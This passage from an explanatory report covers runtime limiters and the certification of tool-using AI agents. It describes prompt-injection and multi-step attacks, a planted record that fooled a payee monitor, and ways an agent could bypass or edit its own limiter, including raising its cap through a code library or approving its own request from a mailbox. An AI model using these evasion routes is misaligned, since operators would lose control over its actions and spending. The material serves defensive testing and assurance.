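The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. This included the two tools that look customers up, so no conversation could have got past the rule. NOMOS repaired it by exempting the lookup tools.

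These checks examine each rule separately, so they miss pairs of rules that block each other's tools. They also can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In one trial, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests *when* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recordings of successful unguarded runs, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. An operator can test any allowlist this way before enforcing it, if recordings of successful work are available.

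To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues counted how many database changes broke a separate set of reference rules. Unlike LeanGuard's zero, these figures could reveal a mistake in the enforced rules:

| Domain | Violations without the guard | Violations with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

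The guard achieved this while leaving the number of compliant airline changes almost the same (119 without it and 113 with it). But the airline rate without the guard depends on how strictly one reads the policy's confirmation clause. It drops from 66.3% to 36.8% if the clause is read as allowing batch approval of changes.

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On the banking tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Legitimate success fell much further on tasks in the messaging program Slack, from 57.1% to 14.3%, after one repair to the rules cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none. The repaired rule accepts only recipients the user has named, but many ordinary tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading.

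### Rules about earlier calls

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a run. Past-time temporal logic is a precise notation for such rules. LeanGuard uses three of its operators:

- **PREVIOUS** *A* is true if *A* held at the event just before this one.
- **ONCE** *A* is true if *A* has held at some point so far.
- *A* **SINCE** *B* is true if *B* happened at some point and *A* has held ever since.

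Metric temporal logic adds time windows, so ONCE[0, 24] *A* means that *A* held at some point in the last 24 hours. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) use this notation for a rule that an agent may export a record only if somebody consented within the last 24 hours. A violation occurs when

export(*o*) and not ONCE[0, 24] consent(*o*)

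The letter *o* stands for the record, so consent for one record doesn't permit the export of another. The researchers ran the rule through MonPoly, an existing program for monitoring event logs:

| Hour | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consent for record 1 | |
| 12 | Export of record 1 | Allowed, because the consent is 12 hours old |
| 48 | Export of record 1 | Violation, because the consent is 48 hours old |
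| 50 | New consent for record 1 | |
| 60 | Export of record 1 | Allowed, because the new consent is 10 hours old |

All three exports are the same call, so a check that ignored the history would have to allow all of them or none.

The notation can also express a rate limit. Another of the researchers' rules lets an agent operate the same device at most twice in a sliding six-hour window. When a log showed operations at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly reported the third as a violation. Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs themselves, so the examples show that the notation can express the rules, but not how well the rules would work on real agents.

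### What recorded attacks could show

Kekatos and colleagues then applied history rules to recordings of real agents. They used GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful one. Their five rules require an approval earlier in the run for deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings.

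| Recordings | Share flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| 123 legitimate AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |
| 483 STAC attacks | 71.8% |

Three other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC attacks as MonPoly. The programs therefore apply the rules reliably, and the false alarms come from what the recordings contain.

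None of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings includes an approval, so the rules' exception for approved actions never applied. The rules flagged every action of a risky type, which a keyword list could have done. On banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, because banking agents routinely move money.

Better record-keeping alone wouldn't fix this. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything after that. STAC's users send several messages, but only three of its 483 recordings contain an approval before the harmful step. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, requires agents to ask before changing data, and 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings contain an approval in the right place. But it has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a rule would catch.

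The AgentDojo and STAC recordings also show the order of the calls but have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rate limit or an expiry time. The researchers propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, among them the time, the recipient, an approval number, and the state before and after the call.

More specific rules worked better where the recordings did contain useful history. For example, one rule flags a bank transfer only if the payee isn't in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 legitimate runs, though recordings from other models showed the same reduction in false alarms.

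An attacker could defeat the payee rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account record. This hid 94% of the transfers that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The researchers changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

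All of these figures come from replaying finished runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule triggered before the final harmful call, early enough for a limiter to intervene. The replays can't show what the agent would have done after an intervention.

### Token budgets under attack

Researchers have tested loop limits less than tool checks. Chen and colleagues' experiments with Bounded Autonomy are the most detailed so far, although they mainly test token budgets.

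At the start of a run, the system reserves a fixed share of the global token cap for recovery. Each subtask then gets a budget based on the larger of two figures, the calibrated estimate of normal demand and the most tokens its first model call could use, plus a margin. The researchers calculated the estimates from normal runs on training tasks, chose the remaining settings on separate validation tasks, and fixed all of these values before the final test. They did this separately for each model and type of task, so another operator couldn't simply copy the numbers.

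The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks, maximum number of steps and deadline as the system, but no token budgets, progress checks or recovery pool. The results therefore show what these extra controls add to a step limit, not the effect of the step limit itself.

The researchers simulated three attacks that try to waste tokens. At the highest intensity, the results with a Qwen model were:

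| Attack | Tokens without the controls | Tokens with the controls | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of useless text that stay in the agent's record | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The controls worked best against the enormous tool result, where they cut token use by 77%. With the useless text, they cut token use by 22.5%, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. An operator who has to rerun failed tasks could end up spending more.

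The false timeouts most resemble a runaway loop, and there the controls saved only 5%. Each run contained at most four false errors, so even the agent without the controls never got stuck for long. The experiment didn't test a loop of thousands of calls, such as the accounting agent's. In such a loop the global cap would matter most, and its effect can be calculated from the reservations.

Agents completed far more tasks with the recovery pool than without it. Across all intensities of the text attack, they completed 58% of tasks with the pool and 21% without it. The figures were 64% and 23% for the enormous result, and 55% and 31% for the false errors. Without the pool, strict budgets would have contained the attacks partly by causing agents to abandon their tasks.

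In normal runs, the controls barely changed token use, which rose by 0.2% with the Qwen model and fell by 1.4% with a DeepSeek model. Overall success in these runs stayed the same or rose slightly.

### What permitted calls can still do

A limiter that makes no mistakes can still allow harm, because its policy may permit a harmful call, such as a wrong payment to a known supplier. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS refused every transfer to the attacker's account. In eight of 288 attacks, however, the agent sent the requested payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed.

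**Permitted calls can combine into a harmful sequence**, as when an agent copies a confidential inventory into a report and then uploads the report. According to Kekatos and colleagues, STAC's developers report success rates above 90% for attacks built from such steps. A limiter can stop some of these attacks by tracking where data goes. Sistla and colleagues tested one such limiter, Tether, on recorded attacks and legitimate runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked every attack except those that went through systems it doesn't trace, such as databases, and those that broke no rule about data, which were not counted. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of legitimate runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

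**Agents can also cause harm by combining their permissions.** For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer records but not send email, while another may be allowed to send email but not read the records. If they can exchange messages, together they can email the records, which neither allowlist permits. A shared call limit wouldn't prevent this, because it takes only two or three calls. The limiter would have to treat messages between agents as data transfers and keep applying the original restrictions to the data. The τ²-bench experiments don't test this, because each task has only one agent.

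**Other people and systems may trust what the agent produces.** In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, although it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. LeanGuard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2% for the customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged only on the reply.

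A program that acts on the agent's output can make a tool restriction ineffective. The payments agent is allowed to draft payments but not send them. If the bank's software sends every draft at midnight, blocking `send_payment` doesn't stop the agent from causing payments to be made. The operator then has to put the approval step in the bank's software or treat `draft_payment` as a tool that sends money.

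## What can be certified today, and by whom?

A company that buys an agent usually can't inspect its limiter in detail, so it may want an outside body to confirm that the limits work. As of December 2026, none of the main schemes certifies a limiter on its own. The documents that cover tool restrictions and runaway loops also differ in force. Suppose a seller claims that its agent stops after 150 calls:

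| Kind of document | Who checks the claim | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | Nobody has to | The seller's own account |
| Verification standard | Anyone with the skills, including the seller | A test report |
| Certifiable standard | A body that the scheme recognises | A certificate for a fixed period |
| Legal duty | The seller, an approved body or a regulator, depending on the law | A declaration with legal consequences if it is false |

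Certification is available for AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, and for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. OWASP publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, and NIST is planning guidelines for agents. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for some AI systems, and RTS 6 sets them for trading algorithms.

### OWASP's requirements on budgets and loops

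AISVS contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters and assigns each requirement one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production.

According to the standard's *Preface*, an assessor must be able to check every requirement objectively, by testing, inspection or audit. That excludes clauses such as "the agent shall act responsibly".

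According to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article by the assurance company LRQA, the standard's chapter on agents covers execution budgets, loop control, circuit breakers, kill switches and human approval for high-impact actions. Section C9.1 contains the requirements on budgets and loops. The table follows an unofficial copy from April 2026, and version 1.0 may word or number the requirements differently. The tests in the last column are examples that use agents from earlier sections.

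| Requirement | Level | What it covers | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1.1 | 1 | Budgets for depth, parallel work, time, tokens and money, which the agent's runtime enforces | Exceed each budget in turn while staying within the others |
| 9.1.2 | 2 | Totals for everything that one request sets off, with a hard stop | Divide the work among sub-agents and check that the total still stops it |
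| 9.1.3 | 2 | Circuit breakers | Make the accounting agent's formatting tool fail on every call |
| 9.1.4 | 3 | Tests of runaway loops and partial failures | Stop the billing agent after it has started a customer's new billing but before it has stopped the old |

A fifth requirement, 9.1.5, concerns keeping these policies as code, which lets the operator store each version, compare it with the last and test it before use.

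The step from level 1 to level 2 is important for agents that delegate, because level 1 doesn't require a total across all the sub-agents working on a request.

Section C9.1 doesn't specify any numbers, so an agent with a budget of a million dollars could pass. It also lists no separate cap on the number of tool calls. If each turn uses 2,000 tokens and sends one email, a budget of a million tokens allows 500 emails. An operator who wants to allow at most 50 needs an additional limit.

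AISVS also offers little protection against limits that are too tight. An agent that stopped after a single call could probably pass, even though it would be useless. The *Preface* excludes controls that serve only operational or business objectives, and letting legitimate runs finish is arguably such an objective.

OWASP suggests using AISVS for audits, penetration tests and purchasing. A buyer can write an AISVS requirement into a contract and hire a security firm to check compliance, but the firm's report would not be an OWASP certificate. OWASP doesn't certify software against the older web application standard on which AISVS is modeled.

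A contract should also name the version of the standard, because a requirement's number can change. OWASP recommends references such as "v1.0-C9.4.3", which identifies a requirement to replace agents' credentials on a schedule. After releasing a version, OWASP makes any changes in a new one, so the reference keeps its meaning.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's Agent Control Standard standardises checkpoints in agent software, while AISVS lists what an assessor should verify.

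### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance business. The January 2026 version has 49 controls under six kinds of risk, according to *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary by LatticeFlow, which evaluates AI systems. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a certificate should state which version it covers.

Control D003 is the closest to a tool allowlist. According to LatticeFlow's summary, it requires safeguards that prevent an agent's tool calls from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. Control B006 similarly restricts an agent's access and actions to what fits its declared purpose.

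D004 adds outside testing of tool calls at least every three months. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of this control on the compliance site myctrl.tools, lists it as mandatory. The company must produce a report and keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The testers base their scope on the company's list of risks, so they may not test for runaway loops if the list omits them.

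AIUC-1's coverage of loops is less clear. The accounting agent had permission for its 15,000 calls, so a loop of this kind isn't clearly an "unauthorised action" under D003. *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS*, an entry by the security vendor Pillar Security, links this risk to two other controls, B004 and B008. In LatticeFlow's summary, B004 covers outsiders who probe or scrape an AI service, and B008 covers encryption and access controls where the model runs. Neither summary mentions a limit on what the agent itself may do. A buyer would need to check AIUC-1's detailed evidence lists and the audit report for a call cap.

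The Secure Controls Framework, another catalogue, is more explicit. Its *Tool & API Invocation Controls* lists four checks on agents' tool calls: rate limiting, access controls, checks on the format of requests, and checks on the tools' output. But the control doesn't specify a rate or a way to choose one.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes how a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate:

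1. AIUC compares the company's current controls with the standard.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps, which can include changes to policies and software.
3. AIUC tests the system against realistic attacks. The tests cover unsafe tool calls, planted instructions, data leaks and other risks.
4. An independent audit examines the evidence and determines whether the system conforms.

AIUC therefore writes the standard, helps the company meet it and then runs the technical tests. The independent audit is a check on AIUC's work, but an auditor who relies on AIUC's test results may miss whatever those tests missed. A buyer could ask who designed the tests, whether the auditor repeated any, and which faults the testers introduced.

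An insurer that pays for an agent's losses has a financial reason to require tests that predict those losses. In the United States, insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products for fire risk in the 1890s. But an insurer that also earns money from certification has a reason to certify many customers, and it can limit its losses from weak tests by capping payouts.

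Insurers and buyers need comparable incident records to judge whether certified agents cause fewer losses. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends a minimum set of categories for incidents and near misses that works across countries. A limiter stopping a runaway loop could count as a near miss. If companies reported these stops along with the number of runs, insurers could compare how often limiters stop different agents.

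### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Independent certification bodies audit organisations against it. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses its own risks, decides which of the standard's reference controls apply, and must justify any it leaves out. Pillar Security links runaway loops to ISO controls A.6.2.6 and A.4.5. In ISO/IEC 42001, those numbers refer to the controls on operating and monitoring AI systems and on documenting computing resources. These controls could lead an organisation to set a call limit and record each time it is triggered, but neither requires a limit or specifies how one should work.

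An auditor might ask the billing company who is responsible for the agent's limits, when they were last reviewed, and what happened the last time the agent hit one. If the company follows its procedures, it can get a certificate even if the auditor never runs the agent past its 500-call cap. The certificate covers the management system, so a seller shouldn't present it as proof that a particular agent is safe.

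### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would generally qualify, but one that sends invoice reminders probably wouldn't. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

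Two paragraphs of Article 15 bear on runaway loops:

- **Paragraph 4 concerns errors and faults.** A system must be as resilient as possible to them, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The law mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions.
- **Paragraph 5 concerns attacks.** A system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

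Pillar Security links runaway loops only to paragraph 5. That paragraph fits the attack in Forcepoint's simulation, but paragraph 4 fits the accounting agent better, because its loop began with a corrupted database entry. A provider who considered only attacks could overlook corrupted data, which is a more ordinary cause.

Neither paragraph requires an allowlist or a call limit. A provider could use them as part of its fail-safe plan, or could argue that another method achieves the same result. Article 14 is more specific about stopping, and requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An agent interrupted halfway through a task might need to run compensating actions before it halts.

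Harmonised standards are supposed to make such duties easier to test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and another on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, but only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, so following a draft does not create this presumption.

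Providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The Act will therefore require evidence of robustness for many agents, but their buyers will not receive an independent certificate.

### The American guidelines

NIST's work on agents builds on the security controls in its Special Publication 800-53, many of which have blanks for an organisation to fill in. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a control overlay as a set of controls adapted to a particular kind of system, with added guidance.

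NIST control SC-6 requires an organisation to protect the availability of its resources by allocating them, for instance through quotas. An overlay for agents could specify that these resources include tool calls, tokens and money, and require a quota for each in every run. A limiter also has to be a reference monitor, which control AC-25 describes. NIST hasn't published an overlay that applies either control to agents in this way.

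The project has moved slowly. NIST's concept paper, released in August 2025, proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems with several agents. By 20 October 2026, the only draft on the project's page was an annotated outline, dated January 2026, for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or classifications). Both agent overlays were still only proposals.

NIST's overlay project, previously called COSAiS, is now *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. A presidential executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an "SI agent" in a new federal document is an AI agent. NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so a search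 for federal guidance needs both "AI" and "SI".

NIST published two other documents relevant to agents. One, dated 16 October, contains practices for incidents and involved the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The other, dated 27 October, sets out tenets for agent identity. A limiter must reliably identify which agent is making a request, and for whom, to apply that user's permissions or add up a sub-agent's calls. The limiter's log would also be useful evidence after an incident.

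Federal agencies have to apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems, so an overlay could become binding on them. For a private company, it would be voluntary unless a contract or another law required it. In either case, NIST wouldn't issue certificates for agents.

### What could an assessor test?

Existing schemes leave room for a narrower certificate that covers only the limiter. The assessor would need evidence that no call bypasses the limiter, that every limit trips at its stated value, that the agent can't edit the limiter, that each threshold has a recorded reason, and that the system in use is the one the assessor tested.

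The assessor can start by replacing the model with a script that outputs any tool call the assessor chooses. A limiter that relies only on the requests and its own records will respond to the script as it would to the model. The assessor can then test a forbidden call, or a 151st request against a limit of 150, without waiting for the model to make one.

**To look for bypasses**, the assessor replaces each tool with a copy that records every call it receives. Suppose the script makes 100 requests, of which the list permits 60. The recorders should show exactly those 60 calls, each with a matching approval in the limiter's log. The assessor then tries other routes:

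- connecting to a tool directly from the agent's machine;
- searching the machine for passwords and keys;
- making the call through a sub-agent or a different protocol;
- scheduling a job that runs after the agent has stopped.

Some model providers run web search or code execution on their own servers and send the results straight to the model. These calls never pass through the operator's limiter, so the operator has to turn the tools off or get the provider to enforce equivalent limits.

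The assessor also examines the network rules and checks that only the limiter holds the tools' passwords and keys, because failed attempts to bypass the limiter don't prove that no bypass exists.

**To test the limits**, the assessor makes the last permitted call and then one more. But a limiter that passes under normal conditions may fail when something else breaks, so the assessor repeats the test with deliberate faults. For a cap of 150 calls, the faults might include:

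| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The limiter restarts after 149 calls | It allows one more call, because it has kept the count |
| Two sub-agents request call 150 at the same moment | It allows only one of them |
| The counter's database stops responding | It refuses new calls or switches to a prepared degraded mode |
| A tool never replies | It ends the call at the time limit and still counts it |
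| The price of a call is missing | It reserves the highest possible price |
| A tool result contains the text "limit raised to 500" | It keeps the limit at 150 |

The second fault may appear only when two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. Repeating the test at random could miss it, so the assessor can pause the first request between the check and the update, then send the second request.

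**To check that the agent can't edit the limiter**, the assessor lets the script use every tool on the agent's list. The script tries to change the policy file, restart the limiter with different settings and choose a new run identifier. The agent may also have indirect routes. A coding agent that can't change the live policy may still be able to edit the copy in the company's code library. If the company's software automatically installs changes from the library, the agent can raise its own limit. An agent with access to a clerk's mailbox might open an approval email and approve its own request.

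**To check the reasons for a threshold**, the assessor recalculates it from the operator's records. In the earlier record for an invoice-checking agent, the limit of 150 calls was between the longest legitimate run (141 calls) and the loss bound (200 calls). If the provider has since raised the highest price of a call from $2.50 to $4, the loss bound drops to 125 calls. The limiter still stops correctly at 150, but that threshold is no longer justified. The assessor should also confirm that a sample of the 299 runs were separate jobs with verified results.

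The assessor identifies the tested system by recording the versions of the limiter, policy, model, harness and tools, along with a hash of each component whose file the operator has. The assessor has to check every server because one may be running different code, as happened at Knight Capital, where the new code was on only seven of eight servers.

A certification body could run such a scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, but someone would first have to write the requirements and specify the tests. AISVS could supply some of them, but the scheme would also need rules for thresholds and changes after certification.

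### Which changes void the certificate?

A certificate that expired whenever anything changed would rarely be valid, because companies update agents often. A certificate that survived every change would soon describe a system that no longer existed. A workable scheme can link each piece of evidence to the parts it depends on:

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| The limiter's code or the machine it runs on | All tests of bypasses, limits and editing |
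| A new tool, or a new version of one | The tests of bypasses and editing, the policy for that tool, and the loss bound |
| A new model version or prompt | The records of legitimate workloads, and a check for new ways to call tools |
| A new harness | The records of legitimate workloads and the bypass tests; everything if the limiter is part of the harness |
| A higher price for a call | The loss bound |
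| A different threshold | The reasons for it and a test at the new value |

Changing the model doesn't affect how the limiter counts to 150, but it can affect whether 150 is enough. It can also expose an old fault in the limiter if the previous model requested one tool at a time and the new one requests ten at once, because the limiter may then have to handle simultaneous calls for the first time. The operator should use a dated version of the model where possible, because a provider may otherwise change the model without changing its name.

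The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This test is useful for limiters because it encourages planning. If the assessor tests caps from 50 to 200 calls, the operator could later raise the cap from 150 to 180 with a new written reason and a test at the new value, but raising it to 1,000 would require a full assessment. European rail rules similarly let operators choose a driver's time limit within a fixed range.

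The Act also sets a maximum life for notified bodies' certificates, generally four years for the high-risk uses it lists and five for regulated products. Those periods are long for an agent, whose model may change several times a year. AIUC-1's tests every three months suit agents better, but a company could replace a tool the day after a test and use it for almost three months before the next one. AIUC-1 partly protects against this by requiring internal tests before the company deploys a change that needs formal approval, and a record of who approved it. The rule for which changes need approval is therefore as important as the interval between tests.

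### Why certify the limiter and not the agent?

An assessor can test every state of a small limiter. Suppose a limiter permits three tools, refuses everything else and stops after 150 requests. The count can have 151 values, from 0 to 150, and each request is for one of the three tools or for something else. That makes 604 combinations, which a script can test in minutes. Conditions on arguments add far more combinations, but an assessor can test the boundary values. For complex policies, a developer can prove properties of the code, as Sankar and colleagues did for LeanGuard.

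An agent's possible inputs include every document it might read and every result a tool might return, so an assessor can only sample them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 causes serious harm, the assessor would need about 300,000 independent runs with no serious harm. The runs would also have to resemble real work, and a new model version would require a new set.

Engineers already use this division for other functions they can't fully verify, as in aviation's run-time assurance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, similarly has a category for AI that is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. A limiter outside the model is meant to provide the same separation. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO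 and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

Certification under IEC 61508 is further off for most agents. An integrity level applies to the whole safety function. For a limiter on a cloud server, that would include the operating system, the network and the database that stores the counts. Few office agents would justify the cost of producing evidence for all of these. For an agent that can operate machinery, a separate safety controller with its own limits is more realistic.

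A critic could object that all this certifies the wrong thing. Buyers want to know whether the agent will do its job properly, and they can't learn that from a working limiter. The certificate might even do harm if buyers read "certified limiter" as "safe agent" and give the agent more access.

The objection is right about what the certificate leaves out. Buyers still need to test the agent on their own tasks, and those tests also show how often the limiter will have to intervene. But a correct limiter can cap the loss from a rare failure, which even good test results can't do, as long as the policy covers the calls that cause the loss. The cap holds whether the failure comes from an attacker, a corrupted record or a new model version.

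The certificate can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating the largest loss the limiter permits. For example, the payments agent's bank sends every draft at midnight. If the agent may draft up to $10,000 at a time without approval and make 150 calls in a run, a limiter that works perfectly could still let almost $1.5 million go to the wrong suppliers. A buyer who saw that figure would probably also ask for a cap on the total amount.
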